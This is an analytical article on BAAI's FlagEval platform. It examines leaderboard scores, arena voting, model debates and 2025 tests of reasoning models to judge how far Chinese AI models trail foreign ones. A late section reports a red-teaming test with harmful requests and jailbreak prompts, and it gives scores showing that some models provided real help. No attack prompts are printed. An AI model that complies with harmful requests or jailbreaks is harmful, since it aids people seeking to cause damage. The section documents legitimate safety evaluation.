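# BAAI's FlagEval and the gap between Chinese and foreign AI models

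## FlagEval and its scored leaderboards and reports, 2023 to 2025

FlagEval (天秤, "balance scales") is a platform for testing artificial intelligence models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, opened it in June 2023, some months after ChatGPT set off a rush among Chinese companies to build large language models. FlagEval runs Chinese and foreign models through the same tests and ranks them, and the foreign models are nearly always American. The rankings therefore provide evidence on whether the best Chinese models trail the best foreign ones, and by how much.

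The oldest kind of FlagEval evidence is the scored leaderboard, which gives each model a score for its answers to a fixed list of questions. The scores run to two decimal places, but how reliable they are depends on who sets the questions, what the questions are and how many there are.

### The institute behind the tests

BAAI was founded in November 2018 with backing from China's science ministry and the Beijing city government. Its founding members include AI companies, universities and research institutes. It became well known in 2021 for Wu Dao, a model whose second version had 1.75 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. BAAI has also used FlagEval to test Aquila, its own family of language models, which it released in 2023 for anyone to download. It has less at stake in the results than a company selling a model,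 but it still has ties to the industry it evaluates.

In March 2025 the US government added BAAI to the Entity List, its register of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accuses BAAI and a second Beijing organisation of acquiring and trying to acquire American items "in support of China's military modernization", and of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. The licence requirement covers every item under US export rules, including some made abroad, and applications face a presumption of refusal. BAAI objected strongly, describing itself in a statement quoted in ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* as a "private non-profit scientific research institution". The American charge makes BAAI a party to the rivalry that its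 leaderboards measure, but it is no evidence that FlagEval's scores are skewed, because it concerns models and chips, not the testing of other people's models.

### From questions to a score

FlagEval sorts its tests by capability, task and metric. A capability is the skill being tested, such as reasoning or mathematics. A task is the form of the test, such as picking one of four answers or writing a free reply. A metric turns the reply into a number. The simplest is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. BAAI's *FlagEval evaluation platform*, the project's description of itself as it stood in 2025, lists more than 40 capabilities, five tasks and four categories of metrics, and says that over 800 models are covered. In a 2024 description, BAAI named the project's four fields as text, images, audio and combinations of them. A leaderboard's overall score is an average over many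 combinations of capability, task and metric, so it changes when the testers change which combinations they include or how heavily each one counts.

The more important division is between objective and subjective evaluation. Objective evaluation uses questions with fixed correct answers, so a program can score the replies. It costs little and is repeatable, but it can only test abilities that such questions can measure. Subjective evaluation covers open-ended replies, such as essays or advice, which somebody has to judge. It is closer to what people use chatbots for, but the judge's biases affect the scores.

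In 2023 FlagEval drew its Chinese objective questions mostly from three multiple-choice collections: a Chinese translation of MMLU, an American test of school and professional knowledge; C-Eval, which runs from middle school to professional level; and GaoKao2023, named after China's university entrance examination. C-Eval has 13,948 questions, according to *TencentLLMEval* (2023), a paper on a different Chinese evaluation. For open-ended answers, BAAI used the Chinese Linguistics & Cognition Challenge. In one part, people judged the answers to 190 questions. In the other, OpenAI's GPT-4 drafted 550 questions, human editors refined them, and GPT-4 alone marked the answers.

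Accounts from the time differ on how far FlagEval's subjective evaluation had progressed. In November 2023 *TencentLLMEval* described FlagEval as mainly objective, with subjective evaluation still under development. Perhaps BAAI was using the two question sets while it built something larger. Either way, multiple choice probably counted for most of any model's ranking that year, and the open-ended part had its own weaknesses. It had only 190 questions, so each one moved the total by about half a point. Where GPT-4 both drafted the questions and marked the answers, models that write like GPT-4 may have scored higher than they deserved. That would favour foreign models, or Chinese models trained on GPT-4's output.

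Asking the questions in Chinese mostly has the opposite effect, favoring Chinese models. A Chinese developer normally trains on more Chinese text than an American one does, and examinations written in China reward knowledge of Chinese literature, history and law. A foreign model can lose points on them without being weaker at reasoning or programming. The translated MMLU is a partial exception because its subject matter includes American topics such as US history and law. Even so, a gap on these questions is a gap in Chinese-language performance and doesn't show how the models compare in English or in writing code.

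Another problem is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall answers instead of working them out, which raises its score without any gain in ability. Public question sets are vulnerable because developers collect training text from the same internet on which researchers publish tests. New examination papers help because existing models cannot have seen them, but the benefit is temporary. A model trained a year after the 2023 entrance examination could easily have seen its questions. BAAI has responded by writing its own questions and keeping them private. By mid-2024 FlagEval had a large stock of original, unpublished test sets, according to the Chongqing Evening News (2024).

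Keeping the questions secret helps protect the test, but not completely. To test a closed model, which is available only through its maker's service, BAAI has to send the questions to the maker's computers, and a company that stores the requests it receives could later find them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a question is fair, whether its answer key is right, or which country's models it suits.

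### The June 2024 leaderboard

In mid-June 2024 BAAI released a leaderboard on which a Chinese model nearly matched GPT-4. In the objective evaluation of closed models, GPT-4 came first with 76.11 points and ByteDance's Doubao-Pro came second with 75.96. The next three places also went to Chinese models: Baidu's ERNIE 4.0, Baichuan's Baichuan3, and Moonshot AI's Moonshot-v1. In the subjective evaluation Doubao-Pro again came second, ahead of both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI had introduced that May.

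These figures come from a Chongqing Evening News article that promotes Doubao. Besides the leaderboard, it covers Doubao's low prices, a Fudan University test of examination mathematics on which Doubao also beat GPT-4o, and a roadshow by Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. The scores are specific and may be correct, but the newspaper had good reason to leave out any columns in which Doubao did badly.

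Gaps between models are commonly stated in points, rank or time. In this table, Doubao-Pro trailed GPT-4 by 0.15 points and one place. The time lag is how long after a foreign model reached some level a Chinese model reached it too. OpenAI released the original GPT-4 in March 2023 and ByteDance released Doubao-Pro on 15 May 2024, so the lag is fourteen months if the two scores are treated as equal. But OpenAI kept updating GPT-4 and issued a new version as late as April 2024. If BAAI tested that one, the lag is about a month. The newspaper gives only the name "GPT-4", so the 0.15-point difference is compatible with China being a month behind or more than a year behind.

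A gap of 0.15 points also cannot establish that GPT-4 was ahead. Any test is a sample of the questions that the testers might have asked, and another sample would have produced slightly different scores. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, the standard error of its score (the typical size of that chance variation) is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For a score of 76 per cent on 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.35 points, and the usual 95 per cent margin is about 2.6 points in either direction, roughly twice the standard error. With 10,000 questions, the margin is still about 0.8 points.

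Both models answered the same questions, so a better comparison counts only the questions that exactly one of them got right. Suppose, generously, that the test had 20,000 questions and that 3,000 of them fell into this group. A lead of 0.15 points would then mean that GPT-4 alone got 1,515 right and Doubao-Pro alone got 1,485. Tossing a fair coin 3,000 times would produce an imbalance at least that large more than half the time. At the same rate of disagreement, the test would need about a quarter of a million questions, some eighteen times as many as C-Eval contains, before a lead of 0.15 points was significant at the 95 per cent level.

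FlagEval's total is an average over capabilities, not a plain count of right answers, and the newspaper does not report how many questions it is based on, so the margin of error is unknown. It would have to be extremely small for the order of the top two models to mean anything. The sensible reading is that they tied on these questions, though with a margin of a point or two, either could be slightly better.

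The total also depends on how each capability is weighted. Doubao-Pro ranked first on objective evaluation in both knowledge and mathematics but second overall, so GPT-4 must have scored higher on other capabilities. If one model scored 80 in reasoning and 72 in knowledge, and another scored 76 and 75, the first would win by 76 to 75.5 with equal weights. If knowledge counted twice, the second would win by 75.3 to 74.7. Neither weighting is the correct one. When two totals are this close, the choice of weights can determine which model ranks first, and the testers make that choice before any model answers a question.

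It is unclear whether Chinese or foreign models led the subjective evaluation of open-ended answers in Chinese. Doubao-Pro beat both of the OpenAI models named but came second, and the Chongqing Evening News does not name the winner, which could have been another Chinese model or a foreign model from a company other than OpenAI. Beating GPT-4o was still a notable result for a month-old model in a category where users' preferences matter most.

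There is a similar doubt about the foreign models in the objective table. GPT-4 is the only one in the top five, which does not include GPT-4o or the best models Anthropic and Google offered by then, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Either these three scored below Moonshot-v1, which would be surprising, or BAAI did not include them in that ranking. If BAAI left them out, the table measures the gap between Chinese models and GPT-4, and the gap to the best foreign model may have been larger.

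### Why the open-weight leaderboard cannot measure the whole gap

BAAI's team also runs the Open Chinese LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) on Chinese-language tests. The testers can run these models on their own machines, so the questions need not pass through the developer's servers, and others can download the same models and repeat the tests. FlagEval keeps the underlying data on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with separate files of requests and results for language models and for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text.

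But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the parameters of their leading models, so the ranking excludes them. It compares Chinese open-weight models with foreign open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. Suppose the best closed foreign model would score 85 on these tests, the best open-weight foreign model scores 75 and the best Chinese one 78. The leaderboard would show China ahead by three points, even though the Chinese model is seven points behind the best foreign model. Tests of open-weight models alone cannot measure the ten-point gap between closed and open foreign models. The Chinese-language test data also tilt the results, as described above.

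The June 2024 table has the opposite limit, because it ranked only closed models. By then some of the strongest Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, were releasing open-weight models. The Chongqing Evening News calls Doubao-Pro the highest-scoring Chinese model but doesn't make clear whether the comparison includes open-weight models.

### The other rounds

By the same newspaper's count, FlagEval had completed more than 1,000 evaluations of models from around the world by July 2024. Other than the June scores, however, there are no confirmed standings for 2023, for BAAI's larger rounds of May and December 2024, or for any scored round of 2025, though BAAI may well have published them all. Without them, there is no firm FlagEval score for the gap in image understanding, image generation or video generation, and no way to tell from the leaderboards whether the near-tie in language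 widened or closed over the following year.

By late 2024, BAAI was losing confidence in fixed lists of questions. The organisers of FlagEval Debate, a contest in which models argue against each other, introduced it in Hugging Face's *Letting Large Models Debate* (2024). They wrote that static evaluations and user-driven arenas had both "exhibited their limitations and biases". BAAI nevertheless built its own arena, FlagEval-Arena, where users compare two models' answers side by side. It also continued to use questions that a program can check, including in a FlagEval study of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Hugging Face dates the study to September 2025.

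## Votes by Chinese users and debates between models

FlagEval-Arena, which BAAI opened in late September 2024, compares models using visitors' votes instead of an answer key. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes before the site reveals their names. BAAI took the idea from LM Arena, an American site formerly called Chatbot Arena, whose users mostly write in English and often work in technology. BAAI wanted a broader public in China, so it advertised on WeChat and on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and offered newcomers ready-made prompts. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), the BAAI team's own account of the site, reports tens of thousands of valid votes.

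Hiding the models' names matters in a comparison between countries, because voters might otherwise favour or punish a domestic brand. The site blocks answers that reveal a model's identity and leaves them out of the ranking, but it can't hide a writing style that a regular user recognises.

The site has four arenas: text questions, questions about an image the user uploads, image generation and video generation. For video, users judge clips that BAAI made beforehand from a fixed set of prompts, because visitors would have to wait too long for a new clip.

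### From votes to scores

LM Arena's users can prefer A, prefer B, call a tie or reject both answers. FlagEval-Arena also lets users say whether the answer they prefer is better or much better, which makes six options. Model A gets a weight of 1 if the user finds it much better, 0.75 if better, 0.5 for a tie, 0.25 if B is better and 0 if B is much better. With the milder options available, ties, including votes that rejected both answers, made up 15 per cent of votes, against 36 per cent in a sample from LM Arena.

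The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, turns these votes into arena scores. It gives each model a single number, and the difference between two numbers predicts how users will vote. On the scale that LM Arena and chess ratings use, if A has the score *a* and B has the score *b*, then:

chance that users prefer A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

Two models with equal scores are equally likely to win, and a model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning. A program calculates the scores that best fit all the votes together. This allows it to compare two models that were never paired, using their shared opponents, and to give a win over a strong model more weight than a win over a weak one.

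In March 2025 OpenAI's o1-mini led the text ranking with 1149.16 points, and ByteDance's Doubao-pro was second with 1135.29. Zheng and colleagues don't state their scale, but if it is the usual Elo scale, the difference of 13.87 points means users would prefer o1-mini to Doubao-pro about 52 per cent of the time.

Strictly, that 52 per cent is an average weight, not a share of votes. Suppose four users compare A and B, and their votes give A weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The average is 0.625, which gives A a lead of 89 points. Mild votes also narrow the gaps between scores. If every user mildly preferred A, its lead would be only 191 points. The same number of points therefore represents a different gap on FlagEval-Arena than on LM Arena. The order of the models is less sensitive to the weighting, and Zheng and colleagues saw no notable change in it when they ignored the strength of preferences.

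### The March 2025 rankings

These ten models topped the text ranking. The last column gives each model's rank after correcting for length and formatting, and models that are statistically indistinguishable share a rank.

| Model | Developer | Score | 95% interval | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 1149 | 1136–1161 | 3 |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | 1135 | 1125–1145 | 2 |
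| Nanbeige2-Turbo | Boss Zhipin | 1132 | 1121–1144 | 3 |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu AI | 1125 | 1114–1139 | 1 |
| Yi-Lightning | 01.AI | 1113 | 1099–1123 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 1095 | 1083–1107 | 2 |
| Hunyuan-Turbo | Tencent | 1091 | 1078–1103 | 1 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 1075 | 1065–1084 | 3 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | OpenAI | 1070 | 1058–1082 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 1045 | 1037–1057 | 4 |

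The intervals for three Chinese models, Doubao-pro, Nanbeige2-Turbo and GLM-4-Plus, overlap with o1-mini's, but intervals can overlap even when the difference between two models is real. If the errors are independent, chance could easily explain o1-mini's lead over Doubao-pro, but its 24-point lead over GLM-4-Plus is probably real. OpenAI had the top model by a small and uncertain margin, and Chinese companies had the next six.

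Taken at face value, the table shows no time lag. The Doubao version dates from 28 August 2024, two weeks before o1-mini. Nanbeige2-Turbo, apparently from June 2024, beat OpenAI's August version of GPT-4o by 62 points.

But the table also puts o1-mini 75 points above o1-preview, which means users would choose o1-mini about 61 per cent of the time. OpenAI made o1-mini as the smaller and cheaper of the two, with less general knowledge, so a lead that large shows that the ranking measures something other than overall ability.

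Claude 3.5 was among the strongest models in English at the time, but it did not make the top ten. Zheng and colleagues point out that it also ranked lower in LM Arena's Chinese category. Since two sites with different users produced similar results, BAAI's choice of voters is unlikely to be the whole reason. Claude 3.5 may have written less appealing Chinese.

In the other three arenas, the leading Chinese and foreign models stood as follows.

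| Arena | Model | Country | Score | 95% interval | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image understanding | GPT-4o (November 2024) | US | 1064 | 1048–1079 | 241 |
| | Hunyuan-Vision | China | 1047 | 1034–1062 | 512 |
| | Step-1V | China | 1037 | 1026–1050 | 245 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US | 1018 | 1003–1039 | 194 |
| Image generation | Kolors | China | 1076 | 1056–1101 | 3,035 |
| | Doubao Image 2.0 | China | 1048 | 1024–1068 | 3,047 |
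| | DALL-E 3 | US | 1009 | 991–1035 | 2,826 |
| Video generation | Kling 1.5 | China | 1174 | 1158–1196 | 328 |
| | MiniMax 01 | China | 1108 | 1095–1128 | 847 |
| | Runway Gen-3 | US | 1078 | 1064–1095 | 1,201 |

In image understanding, two versions of GPT-4o came first and second. The newer one led Tencent's Hunyuan-Vision by 16 points, which corresponds to a 52-to-48 preference, and the two models' confidence intervals overlap.

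The intervals in this arena also look too narrow. Chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so a model with 241 votes should have an interval nearly four times as wide as o1-mini's, which is based on 3,207. The published widths are almost the same, and Zheng and colleagues don't explain why. If GPT-4o's interval were about 45 points either way, it would overlap even with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in sixth place. HKU Business School's *Assessing Image Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models in Chinese Contexts* separately tested 20 Chinese and American models in Chinese and put GPT-4o and Claude in the top two places, so Claude's sixth place in the arena may well be too low.

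The Chinese leads in generation are clearer. Kolors, from the video company Kuaishou, beat OpenAI's DALL-E 3 by 67 points, or roughly 60 per cent to 40, and the intervals don't overlap. However, DALL-E 3 was the only foreign model among the six shown in the ranking, and OpenAI had released it in autumn 2023. Beating it in March 2025 doesn't establish a lead over the best American image generators at the time.

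Kuaishou's Kling 1.5 was 95 points ahead of Runway Gen-3, which means that users would prefer it about 63 per cent of the time. That lead is large enough to hold even with wider intervals, but it may reflect release dates more than countries. Kling 1.0 came out in June 2024, the same month as Gen-3, and scored 109 points lower, at 969. Kling 1.5 followed in September. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 don't appear in the top ten.

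### Why the text scores are so close

BAAI's team sorted about 2,000 text prompts by hand. Of these, 68 per cent were requests for information, 13 per cent were writing tasks, 8 per cent were about programming and 1.7 per cent were about mathematics. Most leading models can explain a topic or draft a letter well enough, and Zheng and colleagues say that such prompts make the strongest models hard to tell apart.

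A near-tie in the votes could hide a large gap in the harder skills, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a foreign model is so much better at programming and mathematics that it wins 80 per cent of those votes, while users split evenly on everything else. Programming and mathematics make up about a tenth of the prompts, so the model's overall share is only 53 per cent, a lead of about 20 rating points. That is close to the width of a single model's interval in the text table.

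When BAAI added early reasoning models, which take longer to answer, voters also showed a strong preference for models that replied at once. OpenAI was ahead in reasoning models in late 2024, so this preference probably hurt foreign developers more than Chinese ones. It might also explain why o1-preview did so much worse than the quicker o1-mini. BAAI later added a "deep thinking" mode for users willing to wait, in which at least one of the two models is a reasoning model and the reasoning stays hidden until the user votes.

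BAAI's team used a method known as style control to estimate how much formatting influences votes. The team added the differences between two answers in length, headings, lists and bold text to the Bradley–Terry calculation. Each feature gets a coefficient, and a larger one means that the feature is more strongly associated with winning.

| Feature | LM Arena | FlagEval-Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.191 | 0.231 |
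| Headings | 0.043 | 0.156 |
| Lists | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Bold text | −0.001 | 0.170 |

Bold text made almost no difference on LM Arena. On FlagEval-Arena, one more unit of bold text was associated with an advantage of about 30 points, twice o1-mini's lead over Doubao-pro. This estimate assumes that the coefficients are on the natural-logarithm scale normally used in such calculations.

Chinese companies do not seem to have done well simply by formatting their answers to local taste. After correction for style, GLM-4-Plus and Hunyuan-Turbo share first place and o1-mini drops to third. The text scores also move even closer together. In image understanding, the scores spread slightly, and GPT-4o keeps first place.

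Zheng and colleagues warn against concluding that voters are fooled by appearances. Style control shows only a correlation between style and votes, and in the answers that the team read, the well-formatted ones were usually also more thorough or considerate. If good models tend to format well, correcting for style also removes some of the real difference in quality. Neither ranking is definitive, and the only finding they share is that the best text models were close.

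The choice of models also limits the comparison. BAAI mainly entered models by Chinese companies, which partly explains why six of the top ten are Chinese. It left out some very recent models because their scores still varied too much. The ranking therefore reflects the state of the field in late 2024. All ten models in the text table date from that year, and neither DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, nor Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, is among them.

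Votes on other sites have continued to show small gaps. In the last week of August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 Max, by 19 points on Arena (formerly LM Arena), according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the technology site IT之家. In September, the Chinese video site Bilibili opened an arena where the site's video creators set their own tasks. When it opened, GPT-6 Astra ranked first and Chinese models took three of the top five places, according to 财经网's *B站AI无限竞技场今日上线！榜单TOP 5国产模型占据三席* (2026).

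### FlagEval Debate

FlagEval Debate is meant to separate models faster than arenas do. Its organisers complained that too many arena comparisons end in ties, that voters reward a familiar style, and that the two models never respond to each other. In a debate, one model argues for a proposition and another argues against it, and each must respond to what its opponent has just written. The contest runs in Chinese, English, Korean and Arabic. Experienced debaters judge the reasoning, depth of argument and language, while ordinary users vote for the side they prefer.

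BAAI ran trials in the third quarter of 2024. According to the organisers' post on Hugging Face, all the entrants could debate, though some small open-weight models went off topic. One model wrote speeches for both sides, and others agreed with their opponents when they should have argued against them. BAAI reduced these errors by rewriting the instructions and changing the input format, so a model's result depended partly on the quality of its prompt.

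That preparation was unequal, because StepFun, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Zhipu AI tuned their own entries, while BAAI configured the other eight: four models from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and one each from Alibaba, 01.AI and DeepSeek. A developer knows how its own model behaves and has a reason to keep adjusting it until it wins, whereas BAAI had eight to configure. The organisers expected tuning to improve performance significantly.

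If ByteDance's model beat OpenAI's under these conditions, better preparation might be the reason. A win for OpenAI's model would be stronger evidence, because it would have come despite worse preparation. The fairest comparison between the countries would use only the eight entries that BAAI configured, which still leaves three Chinese and five American models.

The organisers also say that a few hundred matches were enough to reveal clear differences, with one model well ahead on wins and another losing many matches. That is plausible for the best and worst models. But if 13 models shared 300 matches evenly, each would play about 46, and a model that won half of them would have a margin of error of plus or minus 14 percentage points, so the order of the models in the middle would be mostly chance.

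BAAI kept the models anonymous in these early results to give developers time to finish tuning and to collect more votes and expert reviews. The late-2024 debates have no confirmed standings, so they don't yet show which country's models argued better.

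## Tests of reasoning models on newly collected questions, 2025

Users of FlagEval-Arena rated the best Chinese and foreign models nearly equal, but few asked for help with hard problems, where models can differ widely. In September 2025, BAAI's FlagEval team published reasoning models' scores on such problems in the *FlagEval Findings Report* (Qin, Yue and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's models beat every Chinese model by 14 to 40 points on six of the nine text tasks. The best models from other American companies mostly scored much closer to the Chinese ones.

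Qin and colleagues wanted to know when a long chain of reasoning helps and how models behave while producing it. They didn't frame the study as a comparison between countries, and the gaps below are calculated from their tables.

### How the team built the test

To limit contamination, the team used questions too new for most of the models to have seen in training. It took 41 college questions from 2025 coursework with official solutions, and 36 programming problems from contests held since May 2025 on LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. It also used 31 puzzles published since 1 May from Connections, a New York Times game in which players sort 16 words into four groups. The team wrote 19 word puzzles in the style of a quiz on the American broadcaster NPR, and gave the models 19 messages to decipher without revealing the encryption method. Another 57 prompts tested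 whether a model obeys rules that a program can check, such as a minimum word count.

The team tried out candidate college questions on FlagEval-Arena and dropped those that nearly every model solved. This helps distinguish the models, but it also makes the gaps between them larger than they would be on ordinary coursework.

Reasoning models can answer the same question differently each time, so each model answered every question four times. The figure after the ± sign is the standard deviation of the model's four scores, a measure of how much they varied.

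Contamination was still possible for GPT-5 and several of the Chinese models, which came out between July and September 2025, after many of the questions had appeared online. But contamination can't explain the gap on the Connections puzzles, where OpenAI's o3 scored 91.1 and the best Chinese model scored 70.2. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, before the New York Times had published any of the puzzles in the test.

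### The gap on each text task

The table shows the best result on each side, from any model and setting. It leaves out Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which the team added in November. Qwen3 is a family of models from Alibaba, and Grok 4 comes from Elon Musk's company xAI.

| Task | Questions | Best foreign | Best Chinese | Gap | Best foreign outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers | 19 | 90.8 ± 5.0 (GPT-5) | 67.1 ± 9.0 (Qwen3-235B) | 23.7 | 67.1 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
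| College questions | 41 | 76.2 ± 3.1 (GPT-5) | 62.2 ± 10.1 (DeepSeek-R1) | 14.0 | 62.8 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Radio-style word puzzles | 19 | 72.5 ± 2.9 (GPT-5) | 55.0 ± 0.0 (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 17.5 | 69.7 (Grok 4) |
| Connections | 31 | 94.4 ± 3.1 (GPT-5) | 70.2 ± 7.2 (Qwen3-235B) | 24.2 | 75.8 (Grok 4) |
| LeetCode | 36 | 75.7 ± 2.8 (GPT-5 mini) | 35.3 ± 5.4 (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 40.4 | 39.7 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
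| Instruction following | 57 | 88.6 ± 1.0 (GPT-5) | 73.7 ± 2.0 (Qwen3-Next) | 14.9 | 78.5 (Grok 4) |
| Multi-turn instructions | 63 | 94.0 ± 0.8 (GPT-4.1 mini) | 91.7 ± 0.8 (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 2.3 | 93.7 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Long-context queries | 103 | 89.3 ± 2.1 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 87.4 ± 1.4 (Qwen3-235B) | 1.9 | 89.3 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Obscure facts | 39 | 85.9 ± 1.5 (o3, Grok 4) | 75.0 ± 5.3 (DeepSeek-V3) | 10.9 | 85.9 (Grok 4) |

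On each of the first six tasks, o3 also beat every Chinese model, including DeepSeek-V3.1, which came out on 21 August, more than four months after o3. As a rough estimate, then, the Chinese models in the study were more than four months behind OpenAI on those tasks. How much more is unclear, because the team tested no OpenAI reasoning model released before o3.

Most of the gap disappears when OpenAI's models are excluded. The best result from any other foreign company is less than six points ahead of the best Chinese one on seven of the nine tasks, including ciphers, where the two are level. On the other two, the radio-style puzzles and the obscure facts, Grok 4 leads by more than ten points. OpenAI's full lead still matters for measuring how far China trails the best foreign model. But Google and Anthropic trailed OpenAI by similar margins on several tasks, so the gap reflects OpenAI's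 strength in mid-2025 more than any weakness common to Chinese developers.

Taking the best result on each task also makes the Chinese side look stronger, because it combines the strengths of several models. DeepSeek-V3.1 in its thinking mode trailed GPT-5 at its highest setting by 35 points on Connections and 30 on ciphers, compared with a gap of 24 on each task when the best results are used. The Qwen3 models were uneven too. On Connections, Qwen3-Next scored 70.2 in its ordinary version and 27.4 in its reasoning version, although the team notes that some of the reasoning may have been cut off before it finished.

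The tasks use different metrics, so FlagEval's *A Preliminary Contamination-Free Evaluation of Reasoning Models*, the study's project site, gives no overall text score to compare with these gaps.

### The tasks with almost no gap

In the long-context task, models answered questions about recent scientific papers, given the full text. Qwen3-235B scored 87.4, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 both scored 86.7. GPT-5 scored no higher than 79.6. Most of the questions were about facts stated in the paper, so they tested careful reading more than problem solving. Still, reading long documents is a common use of these models, and models from two Chinese companies did better than OpenAI's and came close to Anthropic's.

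The near-tie on multi-turn instructions means much less, because the task was probably too easy to reveal a gap between the leaders. It tested whether a model keeps to a request over several exchanges, for example by giving a reminder whenever the user mentions a certain topic. Most models scored around 90. Microsoft's small Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 93.7, almost the top score, but only 3.5 on the single-prompt instruction test.

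### Why the LeetCode gap is probably too large

DeepSeek-V3.1 did well on LeetCode compared with models from companies other than OpenAI. In thinking mode it scored 35.3, against 21.3 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 33.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though its lead over Gemini is well within the error bars. On the hard problems it scored 21.9, more than any other non-OpenAI model. All the scores on the hard problems are multiples of 1/32, which suggests there were only eight such problems, each attempted four times.

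GPT-5 mini's scores, however, raise doubts about the whole task. It got 68.4 at low reasoning effort, 25.7 at medium effort and 75.7 at high effort. Programming skill can't explain a drop that large. On the easy problems, GPT-5 mini at medium effort, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 without thinking all scored 42.9, or three problems out of seven, in all four runs.

The likely cause is the format of the input. Some programs had the right logic but expected numbers separated by spaces when the test supplied a bracketed list. Qin and colleagues counted those programs as wrong, treating the failures as errors in following instructions. This is defensible because a program that can't read its input is useless, but it means the 40-point gap reflects both how well models solved the problems and whether they noticed the input format. OpenAI's best models were probably ahead on both,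 and the gap in algorithmic skill alone could be much smaller.

### Small samples, English puzzles and missing models

The error bars show how much a score varies when a model answers the same questions again, but not how much it would vary with different questions. With only 41 college questions, the choice of questions could move a score of 76 by as much as 13 points either way. GPT-5's 14-point lead over DeepSeek-R1 on this task amounts to about six questions.

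If the two models' errors were unrelated, a gap would have to exceed about 20 points on the college questions, 25 on ciphers and 29 on the radio-style puzzles to be significant at the 95 per cent level, and none of those three gaps is that large. The LeetCode and Connections gaps are well above their thresholds of 21 and 18 points, and the instruction-following gap is just above its threshold of 14. These thresholds are somewhat too strict, because models tend to find the same questions hard. GPT-5 also beat every Chinese model on all six tasks, which would be very unlikely if there were no real difference. The evidence that a gap exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its size on any one task.

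Language probably widened the gap. Connections and the radio-style puzzles depend on English wordplay, and Connections also draws on American culture. A Chinese developer has less reason to train for either. FlagEval's early leaderboards, which used Chinese examination questions, tilted the other way. Language can't explain the whole gap, because OpenAI also led on the college questions and on ciphers, where knowing American idioms helps less.

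DeepSeek and Alibaba are the only Chinese companies in the text tables. ByteDance, whose Doubao-pro came second in FlagEval-Arena, is missing, as are Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, so the best Chinese model of the time may not have been tested. Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Opus 4.1, is missing too, and Grok 4 has no LeetCode score. The team also did not test agents, systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, although companies were already competing hard in this area.

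All the Chinese models in the text tests were open-weight, while most of the foreign ones were closed. The Chinese models scored higher than the open-weight foreign ones on six of the nine tasks. They beat OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B by 21 points on Connections and by 25 on long-context queries. The comparison is uneven because GPT-OSS-120B is much smaller than DeepSeek's models, but anyone who needed a model to run on their own machines had good reason to choose a Chinese one.

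### Responses to harmful requests

Qin and colleagues also tested the models with 120 harmful requests and 96 "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They scored each answer on how much real help it gave, so a higher score means a less safe model.

| Model | Country | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | US | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | US | 5.8 | 0.0 |
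| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | China | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (thinking) | China | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | 26.7 | 30.2 |
| Grok 3 mini | US | 50.0 | 76.0 |

The scores differ more by company than by country. The team warns that open-weight reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable, but GPT-OSS-120B is an exception, scoring no more than 2.5 on harmful requests and zero on jailbreaks.

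### Questions about images

For vision-language models, the team built and released a separate benchmark called ROME (Reasoning-Oriented Multimodal Evaluation). It has 281 questions in eight categories: college problems, diagrams, puzzles and games, memes, places, unusual objects, sets of several images, and spatial relations. In one question, the model has to use a chart to work out how effective a vaccine must be for cases to fall. In another, it has to say where one man is standing relative to another. Programs mark most answers by looking for key phrases. For diagrams, a language model compares the answer with a reference. A location that is right but imprecise earns half a point.

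| Model | Country | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (added in November) | US | 69.4 ± 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | 61.2 ± 0.6 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | US | 60.3 ± 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | US | 38.3 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | China | 28.9 ± 0.1 |
| QVQ-72B | China | 26.8 ± 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | China | 17.0 ± 1.4 |

In September, the best foreign model led the best Chinese one by 32 points on 281 questions, a gap too large for chance to explain. The gap was about 23 points on diagrams and 40 on guessing where a photograph was taken.

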